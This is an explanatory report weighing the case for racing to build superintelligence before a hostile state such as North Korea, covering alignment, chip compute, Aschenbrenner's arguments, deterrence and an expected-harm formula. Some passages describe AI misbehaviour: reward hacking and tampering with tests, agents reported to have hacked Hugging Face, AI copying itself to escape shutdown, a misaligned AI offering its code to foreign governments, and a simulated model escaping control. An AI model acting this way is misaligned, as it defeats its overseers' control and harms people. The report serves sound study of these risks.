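# The fear that a hostile state such as North Korea will build superintelligence first, and the dangers of a rushed race

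## Background: advanced AI, rival states and the fear of coming second

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build artificial intelligence that matches and then surpasses people at most intellectual work. Many of the people working on it think it could be dangerous, and some want to slow down. The standard objection is that if careful developers slow down and a hostile state does not, the hostile state may build it first. In the extreme case, a government like North Korea's would hold the most powerful technology anyone has made. On this view, careful developers have to hurry. But hurrying leaves less time to make the technology safe and may itself cause a disaster, whoever wins.

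Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, worries about both rushing and falling behind. *Seoul must weigh in on AI risks* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes his argument, made in September 2026, that an extra year or two of safety work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party, because beyond that point the rivals pull ahead. Qian quotes that passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, a question nobody could answer clearly.

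### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A single system that could draft a contract, repair a computer program and plan a laboratory experiment, each about as well as a good professional, would come close. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive fields. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is neither, because it can only play chess. A superintelligence would have a similar lead over people in physics, persuasion and military planning as well. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

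Nobody has built a superintelligence. A few writers think AGI has already arrived, and many expect it within a decade. The 2,778 experts who answered a 2023 survey were more cautious, giving AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues note, however, that forecasts of the arrival date have quickly moved earlier in recent years.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. This is hard because developers do not write a modern system's behaviour line by line. They train it, in large part by rewarding results that score well, and the system may find a way to earn the reward that they did not want. For example, an AI rewarded when a program passes its tests might learn to tamper with the tests. Rendall and colleagues see evidence that present systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They cite investigations of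 an incident in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They add that training rewards what a system does, regardless of why it does it. Systems with quite different goals can therefore show the same good behaviour during training and then behave differently in use.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human interests in ways humans can no longer stop. For example, a system might have spread copies of itself across the internet, so that switching off the original would not stop it. The system need not be malicious. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants whose hill is in a valley that engineers are about to flood for a hydroelectric scheme. The likelihood of this is unsettled. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely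 confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to humanity's existence or that it poses none.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI, and they often count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Suppose that training a model takes 10²⁵ operations and that one chip sustains 10¹⁵ of them a second. Ten thousand such chips would finish the training in about twelve days, while a hundred would need more than three years. This is why access to chips comes up in almost every argument about who can build which AI systems.

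Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief would avoid paying for the training run and would need only the far smaller amount of compute that running the model takes. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, while others keep their weights private. Customers of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026 according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), use the model over the internet and never receive its weights.

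People speak of coming first as if it might decide everything partly because AI could speed up its own development. AI research is intellectual work, so AI that is good enough at it could help to design better AI, which would be better still at designing the next generation. Researchers call the runaway version of this loop an intelligence explosion. The writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in 1993, and TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes the form it now takes inside the leading companies, in which a company builds one AI as able as a human software engineer, makes a million copies, and gains a decade's progress overnight. The loop could also run through hardware, if AI helps to design better chips and produce more of them. Doubters reply that good ideas still have to go through procurement, production and use, and that faster thinking does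 not by itself speed up those steps. Vinge also expected the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. But AI agents already do a good deal of the programming at AI companies, and Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably an early stage of the loop.

### Arms races, and whether this is one

In an arms race, two or more states build up their forces in response to each other. Britain and Germany had a naval arms race from 1897 to 1914, in which Britain built more and more battleships because it feared the growing German fleet. Scholars disagree about whether arms races make war more likely. Even a state that wants only security may be wise to arm when new technology makes its existing weapons obsolete, or when attack is easier than defence.

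Such a spiral can begin even if neither side wants to dominate. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. TIME describes an example from a simulation in Paris, where twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played out the contest for AGI. The American team blocked all chip exports to China to protect its lead. The moderator then raised the odds that China would invade Taiwan, which has the most advanced chip factories. The Americans saw the ban as a precaution, but it gave China a reason to seize the factories. The game ended when one team released a powerful model without being sure that it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped and wiped out humanity. The game's designers built its rules around their own belief that such AI is near and probably dangerous, so the ending is not a forecast, but it does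 show the order in which things could go wrong.

The battleship race had no finish line, because a navy that fell behind one year could order more ships the next. This report uses "race" more narrowly, to mean a contest in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will finish first. This definition assumes that the contest has an end point.

A six-month lead matters much more if AI can speed up research. In an open-ended build-up, the laggard reaches the leader's present level in six months, but by then the leader has made another six months of progress, so the gap stays the same. If the leader's AI takes over research and makes progress ten times faster, the leader makes five years of ordinary progress in those six months, while the laggard only reaches the point where the speed-up began. The six-month lead has then become a five-year lead in capability, which might amount to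 a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other means large enough to dominate every rival. More than half the experts in the 2023 survey gave at least even odds that technological progress in general would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

Analysts dispute whether the AI race has a finish line or is open-ended. Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" assumes a finish line. So does much of the alarm about superintelligence, although Rendall and colleagues add that the AI itself might cross it first, rather than the country that built it. Other analysts think that espionage would soon wipe out any lead, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent. Still others think the contest to build the strongest model is the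 wrong one to watch. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, holds that spreading cheap models through the developing world may bring China as much influence as building the best one would. Bloomberg and ПРАЙМ's *Китай обгоняет США в гонке ИИ за счет дешевых моделей, пишет Bloomberg* (2026) brought this view to Russian readers. Today's competition cannot settle the dispute, because a steady gap of some months between the leading countries fits an open-ended race but is also what one would expect just before an intelligence explosion.

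Both sides may not be racing, either. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China, which is odd for a government that believes the race will soon be decided. They worry that talk of a race could start one, because China might begin racing if it came to believe it was already in a race.

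### Who is at the frontier, and why people name North Korea

American companies lead at the end of 2026 and are releasing models quickly. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released twelve between 7 October and 18 November, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in mid-November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Fable 5.2 scored 65. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

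The best Chinese models do about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, even though the United States has roughly sixteen times as much AI compute. The gap is this small partly because Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation, and can adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. The pace of Chinese progress therefore depends partly on the pace of American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* includes an estimate that the gap would be thirteen to fourteen months without such help. Tom's Hardware expects tighter controls on chips and distillation to widen the present gap to as much as nine months.

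Other accounts put China almost level with the United States. *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI* (Lee, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which in March 2026 had the top American model ahead by only 2.7 per cent. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the difference at around 3 per cent in October. These figures conflict less than they seem to with a gap of months, because a few points on a test can represent half a year's work. The November scores show a much wider gap, since 47 is 28 per cent below 65. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Chinese models did worse on some of the tests it added, which explains part of the gap. Even so, the newer evidence suggests a clear American lead rather than a near tie.

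North Korea appears nowhere on these lists. Kim, in *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, judges that it cannot develop a leading model because it lacks advanced chips, data and electricity. It serves as the extreme case because it is an avowed enemy of South Korea and the United States, has nuclear weapons, and is about as closed as a state can be. Most of its citizens are not allowed to use the global internet, and when it exhibited a chatbot in November 2026, the screen showed a warning not to ask about social or political matters, according to *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

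North Korea steals on a scale no other government is known to match. The FBI holds it responsible for taking more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on or about 29 October 2026 (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, 2026). *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (ABC News, 2026) describes the theft as the largest crypto heist in history. *FBI Points Finger At North Korea* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that the same group of hackers took $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025.

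The familiar warning therefore combines North Korea's intentions with China's abilities. Few people would trust North Korea with superintelligence, but China is the state close enough to the frontier to plausibly build it first.

### Three fears that people run together

Someone worried about North Korea and superintelligence may have any of three events in mind, and building faster helps more against some of them than others.

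A hostile state might build superintelligence first, using its own research and compute. Moving faster directly addresses this fear, provided that the state is close behind and that whoever beats it to superintelligence can keep control of the system.

A hostile state might instead develop superintelligence some years after a more trusted country does. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will let many actors develop it on widely accessible hardware. Coming first does not remove that danger, but it gives the leader time to prepare defences or stop the others, so the value of the lead depends on how the leader uses that time.

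The remaining fear is that a hostile state will use somebody else's system, by stealing the weights, downloading an open-weight model or renting a commercial service under a false name. Of these fears, only this one has documented cases, though so far they involve systems well short of superintelligence. Kim writes that North Korea already uses foreign AI models to write malicious software and steal cryptocurrency. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that North Korean-linked workers abroad were using commercial AI to disguise their identities and complete technical assignments. Haste can make misuse worse by putting more capable systems within a thief's reach before their owners have learned to guard them. A break-in might not even be necessary. Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, suggested in 2016 that a misaligned AI could send its own source code to foreign governments,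 ideally ones with little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world.

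## The argument for building it before an adversary does

People who want to hurry often argue that if we do not build superintelligence, an adversary will. The argument contains five claims, and its conclusion follows only if all of them are true.

1. Someone will build superintelligence soon.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain lasting dominance.
3. An adversary's dominance would be far worse than that of one's own side.
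4. Hurrying makes it likelier that one's own side is first.
5. The risk that hurrying adds is smaller than the risk it removes.

A reader can accept most of this list and still reject the conclusion. Someone who dreads Chinese rule would gain nothing by hurrying if China sped up by the same amount, and someone who is almost sure of winning has little reason to take extra risks to win sooner.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the argument: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it brings a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other actor is racing or will race. Another critic, Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that a plan can look good in isolation and turn out badly once rivals react to it. According to Mateusz, people usually debate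 only whether the United States should race, and not the argument's other claims.

### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for racing in Situational Awareness, a book-length series of essays he published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and then founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He expected AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman AI roughly a year later, according to the unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness*.

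He argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of twenty to thirty years destroyed the Iraqi army in a hundred-hour ground campaign. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, though other analysts dispute this.

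The competitor he has in mind is China, which he thinks could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacks. He does not claim to know what the Chinese government intends. His fear rests partly on its record, including the detention of Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong, and partly on what superintelligence would do for any dictator. Past dictators had to worry about coups and uprisings, but one with a perfectly obedient robotic army and police force would not, and the regime might last for ever.

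North Korea has a different role in his argument, as a state that might steal a superintelligence and use it to make weapons. He cites American government assessments that it has a national programme to develop and produce biological weapons but only limited ability to genetically engineer organisms. He asks what would happen if a stolen superintelligence removed that limit, and warns that rogue states could use such weapons to threaten annihilation.

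But his remedy for theft is better security. *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of the series, describes Google DeepMind's security scale, which runs from 0 to 4. He estimates that a company needs level 3 to keep out a state like North Korea, and says that DeepMind admitted to being at level 0. He accepts that tighter security would slow American companies down, but argues that keeping an advantage while moving at 90 per cent of full speed is better than having everything stolen. His fear of North Korea therefore supports guarding model weights much more directly than it supports building faster.

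Aschenbrenner takes the danger of losing control seriously, and he thinks a lead is the best protection against it. He calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". The arms control of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could have overwhelmed the other by secretly building some more. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that broke a treaty could win before anyone responded.

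An alliance of democracies with what he calls a healthy lead could use part of it for safety. If it were two years ahead, it could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check its systems, or move much of its compute from making AI more capable to making it safe. A lead of only two months would leave no margin. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology, and in return the United States would stay out of their internal affairs and share the peaceful benefits.

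The plan depends on government action, most of which has not yet happened. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts on a personal blog, found that by 21 May 2026 most of his predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or gained support, or were on track. But there was still no coordinated coalition of democracies, and the United States had loosened its export controls. The American lead over China, which 80,000 Hours put at about six and a half months, is closer to the two-month race he feared than to the two-year lead he wanted.

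### Whether someone will build it anyway

The claim that someone will build superintelligence soon is partly a forecast about engineering. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's date of 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Technical progress since then has fit Aschenbrenner's forecast better than the expectation that AI would stall.

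The claim is also a forecast about what governments and companies will choose to do, and there is less evidence for this part. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner allows that the Chinese Communist Party might decide that AI threatens its rule and stifle it with regulation. He still recommends planning for an all-out Chinese effort. That may be prudent, but it doesn't show that such an effort exists.

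The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in 2024 and recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the commission for citing no evidence that the Chinese government meant to develop AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out in 2025 that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that many leading models were open-weight. They would expect none of this if states were racing. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

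None of this rules out a secret programme or a change of mind in Beijing. The claim also doesn't require any state to be racing, because companies competing for customers might build superintelligence without government encouragement.

Even so, the argument for hurrying holds only if someone will build superintelligence soon whatever one's own side does. For the United States and China, the two leading countries, this assumption is circular. If American officials hurry because they expect China to build it anyway, and Chinese officials hurry because they expect the same of America, both forecasts come true only because both governments acted on them. An American slowdown would probably also slow Chinese developers, who learn from American models and methods.

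Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, propose that the two countries lead a coalition to restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Because the members would not trust one another, verification is a key part of the plan. Governments might not sign such an agreement or keep to it, and Aschenbrenner's point about cheating is a serious reason for doubt. But whether limits would hold is disputed, and calling superintelligence inevitable assumes that they would not. The claim that it is inevitable is more convincing over several decades, since better algorithms will probably allow many more groups to build it.

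### Whether victory for one's own side would be safe

Aschenbrenner's account of how superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent could apply to any country, not only China. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd protect democracies too, but an American president with a perfectly obedient robotic army would not need their consent. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. Mateusz describes a milder danger, in which a small ruling class, perhaps the government and allied developers, gathers power and erodes the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

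The United States has elections, courts and a divided government, while in China one party already holds power, so it is reasonable to think the danger smaller in the American case. But a race may weaken those American protections. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to hold developers to account. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner recommends security measures that include sealed workplaces, constant monitoring of staff and much less freedom for them to leave. These measures may be necessary to keep spies out, but they would also leave fewer people able to see who commands the system and to object. Aschenbrenner himself writes that anyone with this power would find it hard to resist using it, and he hopes that the American constitutional tradition will be enough to restrain them.

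It also matters who would be worse off if an adversary won. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing serves a nation's interest from the claim that it is morally right. An official in Washington might need only the first claim, but someone in Brazil or Nigeria would want to know how each possible winner would treat people outside its borders.

All these comparisons assume that the winner controls what it has built. If an American system and a Chinese system would each escape human control, people in Chicago and Shanghai are in the same position whichever comes first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state has a decisive strategic advantage only if some person or group there still commands the AI. They add that the intelligence explosion that is supposed to produce this advantage also makes control harder to keep. Mateusz quotes a critic who calls this a "suicide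 race", because both sides lose massively if either one finishes. The builder's values therefore matter only if alignment works. If control would fail nine times out of ten whoever built the system, the choice between governments would affect only one outcome in ten.

Supporters of racing can reasonably reply that some builders are more careful than others. Aschenbrenner expects that China might skip precautions that a responsible American project would take. If so, beating China reduces the chance of losing control as well as the chance of tyranny. But this argument holds only if the Americans are careful, and stay careful while they hurry. Rendall and colleagues doubt that they are careful, since the Trump administration says it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about alignment.

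Winning the race would still be dangerous even if the AI were aligned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, and technical alignment removes only one of them, a takeover by a misaligned system. The people who control an aligned system could still misuse it, and rivals could go to war to stop it from being completed. A series of disruptions could overwhelm society's ability to recover, or competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer ran their own affairs.

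### Whether hurrying removes more risk than it adds

Some supporters of racing think that hurrying adds little risk. They argue that alignment researchers need advanced systems to study, and that these systems may eventually do much of the research themselves, so slowing AI down would slow alignment down too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that alignment research may depend on progress in AI, but they think this argument overlooks how long each generation of systems remains the most advanced. If racing doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation before a more dangerous one replaces it. Governments also have less time to pass laws and negotiate international agreements, which faster AI progress does not necessarily speed up.

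They also argue that much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop. A test showing that a model is dangerous achieves little if the developer releases the model anyway. Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety work also depends on being able to stop. A government that had hurried for years because every month mattered would have to choose to give up some of that time, without being sure how far behind its rival was.

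A simple formula makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose one country, the home side, can go slowly or hurry, and either it or a single adversary will build superintelligence first.

**Expected harm = a[q + (1 − q)b] + (1 − a)r**

- *a* is the chance that the adversary is first.
- *q* is the chance that the adversary, if first, loses control.
- *b* is how bad the adversary's victory is if it keeps control, on a scale where catastrophe counts as 1.
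- *r* is the chance that the home side, if first, loses control.

The part in square brackets is the expected harm if the adversary wins. Loss of control counts as 1, whoever is responsible, and a victory in which the home country keeps control counts as 0. The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Invented case | a | r | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close rival (q = 0.3, b = 0.5): going slowly | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
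| Close rival: hurrying | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Close rival: hurrying, and the rival speeds up too | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Distant but worse rival (q = 0.5, b = 0.9): going slowly | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Distant but worse rival: hurrying | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

With the close rival, the bracket comes to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Going slowly gives 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.32. Hurrying halves the rival's chance of winning and doubles the home side's chance of losing control, which gives 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.29, so hurrying is slightly better. But if the rival speeds up in reply and its chance of winning stays at 0.4, the result is 0.38, which is worse than going slowly.

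The distant rival is more careless and would rule more cruelly, so its victory counts as 0.95 of a catastrophe. Hurrying again halves the rival's chance of winning, but only from one in a hundred to one in two hundred. It also doubles the home side's own chance of losing control, so the expected harm rises from about 0.11 to about 0.20. Even if hurrying removed this rival's chance completely, and its victory would have been a total catastrophe, hurrying would be worthwhile only if it raised the home side's risk of losing control by less than one percentage point.

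A rival's chance of building superintelligence first can therefore matter more than how frightening its government is. A frightening government with almost no chance of getting there first justifies very little extra risk, while a less frightening one that is close behind may justify a good deal. This counts against using North Korea as the reason to hurry, unless its chance of coming first is much larger than it looks. North Korea could raise that chance through theft, but hurrying would not stop it from stealing.

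Almost none of the inputs are settled. In the close-rival case, hurrying is better only if *b* is above about 0.29. Aschenbrenner's fear of a permanent dictatorship would imply a high *b*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that human extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's dominance, which would imply a lower one. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might revive the Cold War attitude of "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Taken literally, that slogan implies that *b* is greater than 1.

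There is no agreement on *q* or *r* either, or on how much hurrying would raise *r*. With the close rival, hurrying stops being worthwhile once it pushes *r* above about 0.24. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey does not give a value for *r*, because power-seeking AI might not escape control, but it shows how far the experts are from a consensus.

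The formula also omits the cures and economic growth that superintelligence might bring sooner, which favours going slowly, and it counts a controlled victory by the home side as harmless, which favours hurrying. If the danger of dictators at home made such a victory 30% as bad as a catastrophe, the advantage of hurrying against the close rival would disappear. It would also disappear if going slowly created a roughly one in ten chance that nobody built superintelligence during the period, provided that waiting itself did no harm.

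Finally, anyone who assigns *b* a high value is assuming that the first state to build superintelligence would gain lasting dominance. If other countries could still defend themselves against a hostile state with superintelligence, its victory might be a grave setback but one they could recover from. In that case, *b* could be low even for a government as brutal as North Korea's.

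## Whether the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the rest

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His definition, which Mateusz quotes, requires an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". A country could have AI two years ahead of anyone else's and still be unable to make its rivals obey. A company could become enormously rich by selling nine-tenths of the world's AI while every government kept its army. Even a large military advantage can not be enough. Mateusz judges that the United States failed against much weaker opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 also did not bring the Soviet Union under American rule.

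Mateusz also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently resisted all attempts at contact. He suggests that even an enormous technological gap may not let the stronger side impose its will by morally acceptable means. But a modern army could take the island in a day if its government did not mind killing the islanders. They are safe because other people have scruples about killing them and because nobody has much to gain there, and people who fear a North Korean superintelligence do not assume that North Korea would have such scruples.

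Losing the race could mean anything from conquest to a loss of influence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis by the American think tank IAPS of how China might see an American superintelligence, counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party has lost power entirely or if the country is no longer a great power. In the second case, China could still govern itself.

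### AI research that speeds itself up

Self-accelerating research could turn a small lead into a large one, though it would not be enough by itself to conquer anyone. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, draws on estimates that better software has recently doubled what developers get out of a given amount of compute about every six months. Automating AI research might make this three to six times faster. At that pace, a six-month lead would put the leader ahead by three to six doublings instead of one, so it would get eight to sixty-four times as much from each chip as its rival.

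The first state to build superintelligence could dominate the rest only if each improvement made the next one easier to find, or at least not much harder. It would also have to keep its methods secret and its systems under control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that adding compute and data brings diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. Better algorithms might escape this limit, but nobody knows for how long. If they do, the cycle of self-improvement could take months. It would take years if researchers also needed many more chips. Sytsma estimates that a chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years to build, and a data centre roughly one to five and a half.

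Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that any single step would be decisive. If AI improves through a long series of levels, a state at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29.

The evidence that this loop has started is mixed. AI agents do much of the programming at AI companies, but that does not show how much faster research has become. If programming takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project finishes only twice as fast, because the experiments and the rest of the work take as long as before.

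A jump in the overall pace of progress would be better evidence. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, combines many tests into one index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 on it in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026. Scores therefore rose about ten points a year up to GPT-5 and about thirteen a year afterwards. The margins of error are several points wide, and heavier spending on chips could explain the faster rise. These scores fit a modest acceleration, but not yet the threefold or sixfold one in the estimates above.

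This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the acceleration could come late, when AI takes over the last tasks that people still do. If AI could do 90 per cent of research instantly, the remaining 10 per cent would limit the speed-up to tenfold. At 99 per cent, the limit would rise to a hundredfold.

### Disarming a nuclear rival

A government that can still destroy its attacker's cities is hard to dominate, so a state seeking world domination would have to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from the Modern War Institute at the American military academy at West Point, describes one possible way to do this, a "wonder weapon" that could override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems.

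James Fearon thinks the first state to build superintelligence would be unlikely to dominate the rest. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that to dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a state would need AI that let it either destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop practically all of them afterwards.

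To destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before launch, the attacker must find every missile submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and buried store, and hit them all at about the same time. If there are a hundred targets and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is only about 37 per cent. Nobody could rehearse such an attack, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender can also add decoys, or move its submarines to places where enemy navies cannot follow, such as Lake Baikal or Lake Superior.

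Better analysis of data from existing satellites and sensors might come within weeks, and Fearon accepts that AI could make today's nuclear forces more vulnerable. But filling the oceans with new sensors, and building enough weapons to strike what they detect, would probably take years, and the rival could use that time to hide its forces better.

Fearon thinks a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike would be even harder to build. It would have to cover a whole country, and nobody could test it against a full attack. Rivals could fire hypersonic missiles, which change course unpredictably, along with large numbers of decoys. Fearon also suggests that a government could do without missiles and smuggle in small nuclear devices, the way drugs are smuggled into well-guarded countries.

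A state might combine a surprise attack with missile defence, so that neither had to be perfect. Suppose the attack leaves the rival with ten missiles and the defences have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one. There would still be about a two-in-three chance that at least one got through. Most governments would find that unacceptable, but one willing to lose a city might not. Fearon thinks leaders would accept such a risk in few circumstances, though this is a judgement more about people than about technology.

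A cyberattack on the systems that carry orders to a rival's nuclear forces could be much quicker because it needs no factories. The attacker would have to enter networks largely cut off from the internet, stay unnoticed, and disable enough of them at the right moment. Fearon expects that stricter isolation, strong encryption and printed code tables could keep intruders out. He adds that the damage would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival restored its communications.

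He is less convincing about the people who run these systems. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort them, but he thinks nuclear weapons might not even be among the five biggest problems in such a world. That may be true of brainwashing, but blackmailing a few officers is much easier, and human spies have done it without AI. A state could protect itself by requiring several people to agree to every important step, but it would need to do so before the attack.

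If Fearon is right, the first state to build superintelligence could not safely invade Russia or China, or force them to give up anything they considered vital. An article from LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, concludes that the winner of the AGI race will not "rule the world" if nuclear deterrence survives, and that the loss of deterrence would gravely threaten international security whoever wins.

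But nuclear deterrence protects only the states that have nuclear weapons and those with an ally willing to use them. Fearon accepts that the first users of military AI might be able to seize territory, although he guesses that AI will favour defenders once several states have it. A state with the lead in AI might therefore still dominate many countries without that protection, even if it could not subdue China.

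### Outgrowing everyone else

Aschenbrenner writes in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a "decisive economic and military advantage". Sytsma studied the economic advantage separately, with a model of two competing economies. In the model, better AI spreads to more uses, developers learn from those uses how to improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. But competitors also copy the leader, and its early advantages wear off. The outcome depends on whether the leader pulls away faster than the others catch up.

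Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, each with different assumptions, and gave the leader a head start between three months and two years. With three months, the leader became a hundred times richer than its rival within twenty years in 39 to 46 per cent of runs, depending on how quickly investment responded. With two years, this happened in 58 to 62 per cent of runs. The gap eventually closed in about a fifth of all runs.

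These percentages are not probabilities that the event will happen, because Sytsma drew the strength of each effect at random from a wide range. For self-accelerating AI research, five-eighths of that range was positive, so most runs assumed some degree of intelligence explosion from the start. Such an explosion occurred in 96 per cent of the runs that ended with a hundredfold gap. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. Still, in the model a short head start can be enough if the loop is strong, and a laggard has to react early. In the explosive cases, once the leader was five times richer, even the strongest countermeasures Sytsma tested prevented the hundredfold gap only about 12 per cent of the time.

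Even an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to produce the hundredfold gap, since power stations and factories take time to build. Sytsma adds that wealth on this scale is not the same as the ability to coerce others. Fearon makes the same point with North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States. In a world without nuclear weapons, it would be almost helpless against a determined great power, but its arsenal makes it quite secure from invasion. He compares war between ordinary armies to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The poorer side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

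Wealth could still bring the lesser kind of victory, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. A country a hundred times richer than its rivals could buy up allies, skilled people and raw materials until those rivals had little influence beyond their own borders.

### Leaks, theft and imitation

All these routes assume that the leader stays ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would, because a rival could steal its model weights. They cite a five-level security scale on which level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Most observers put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take much longer than a few months. A thief would still need the skill to use and improve the stolen model.

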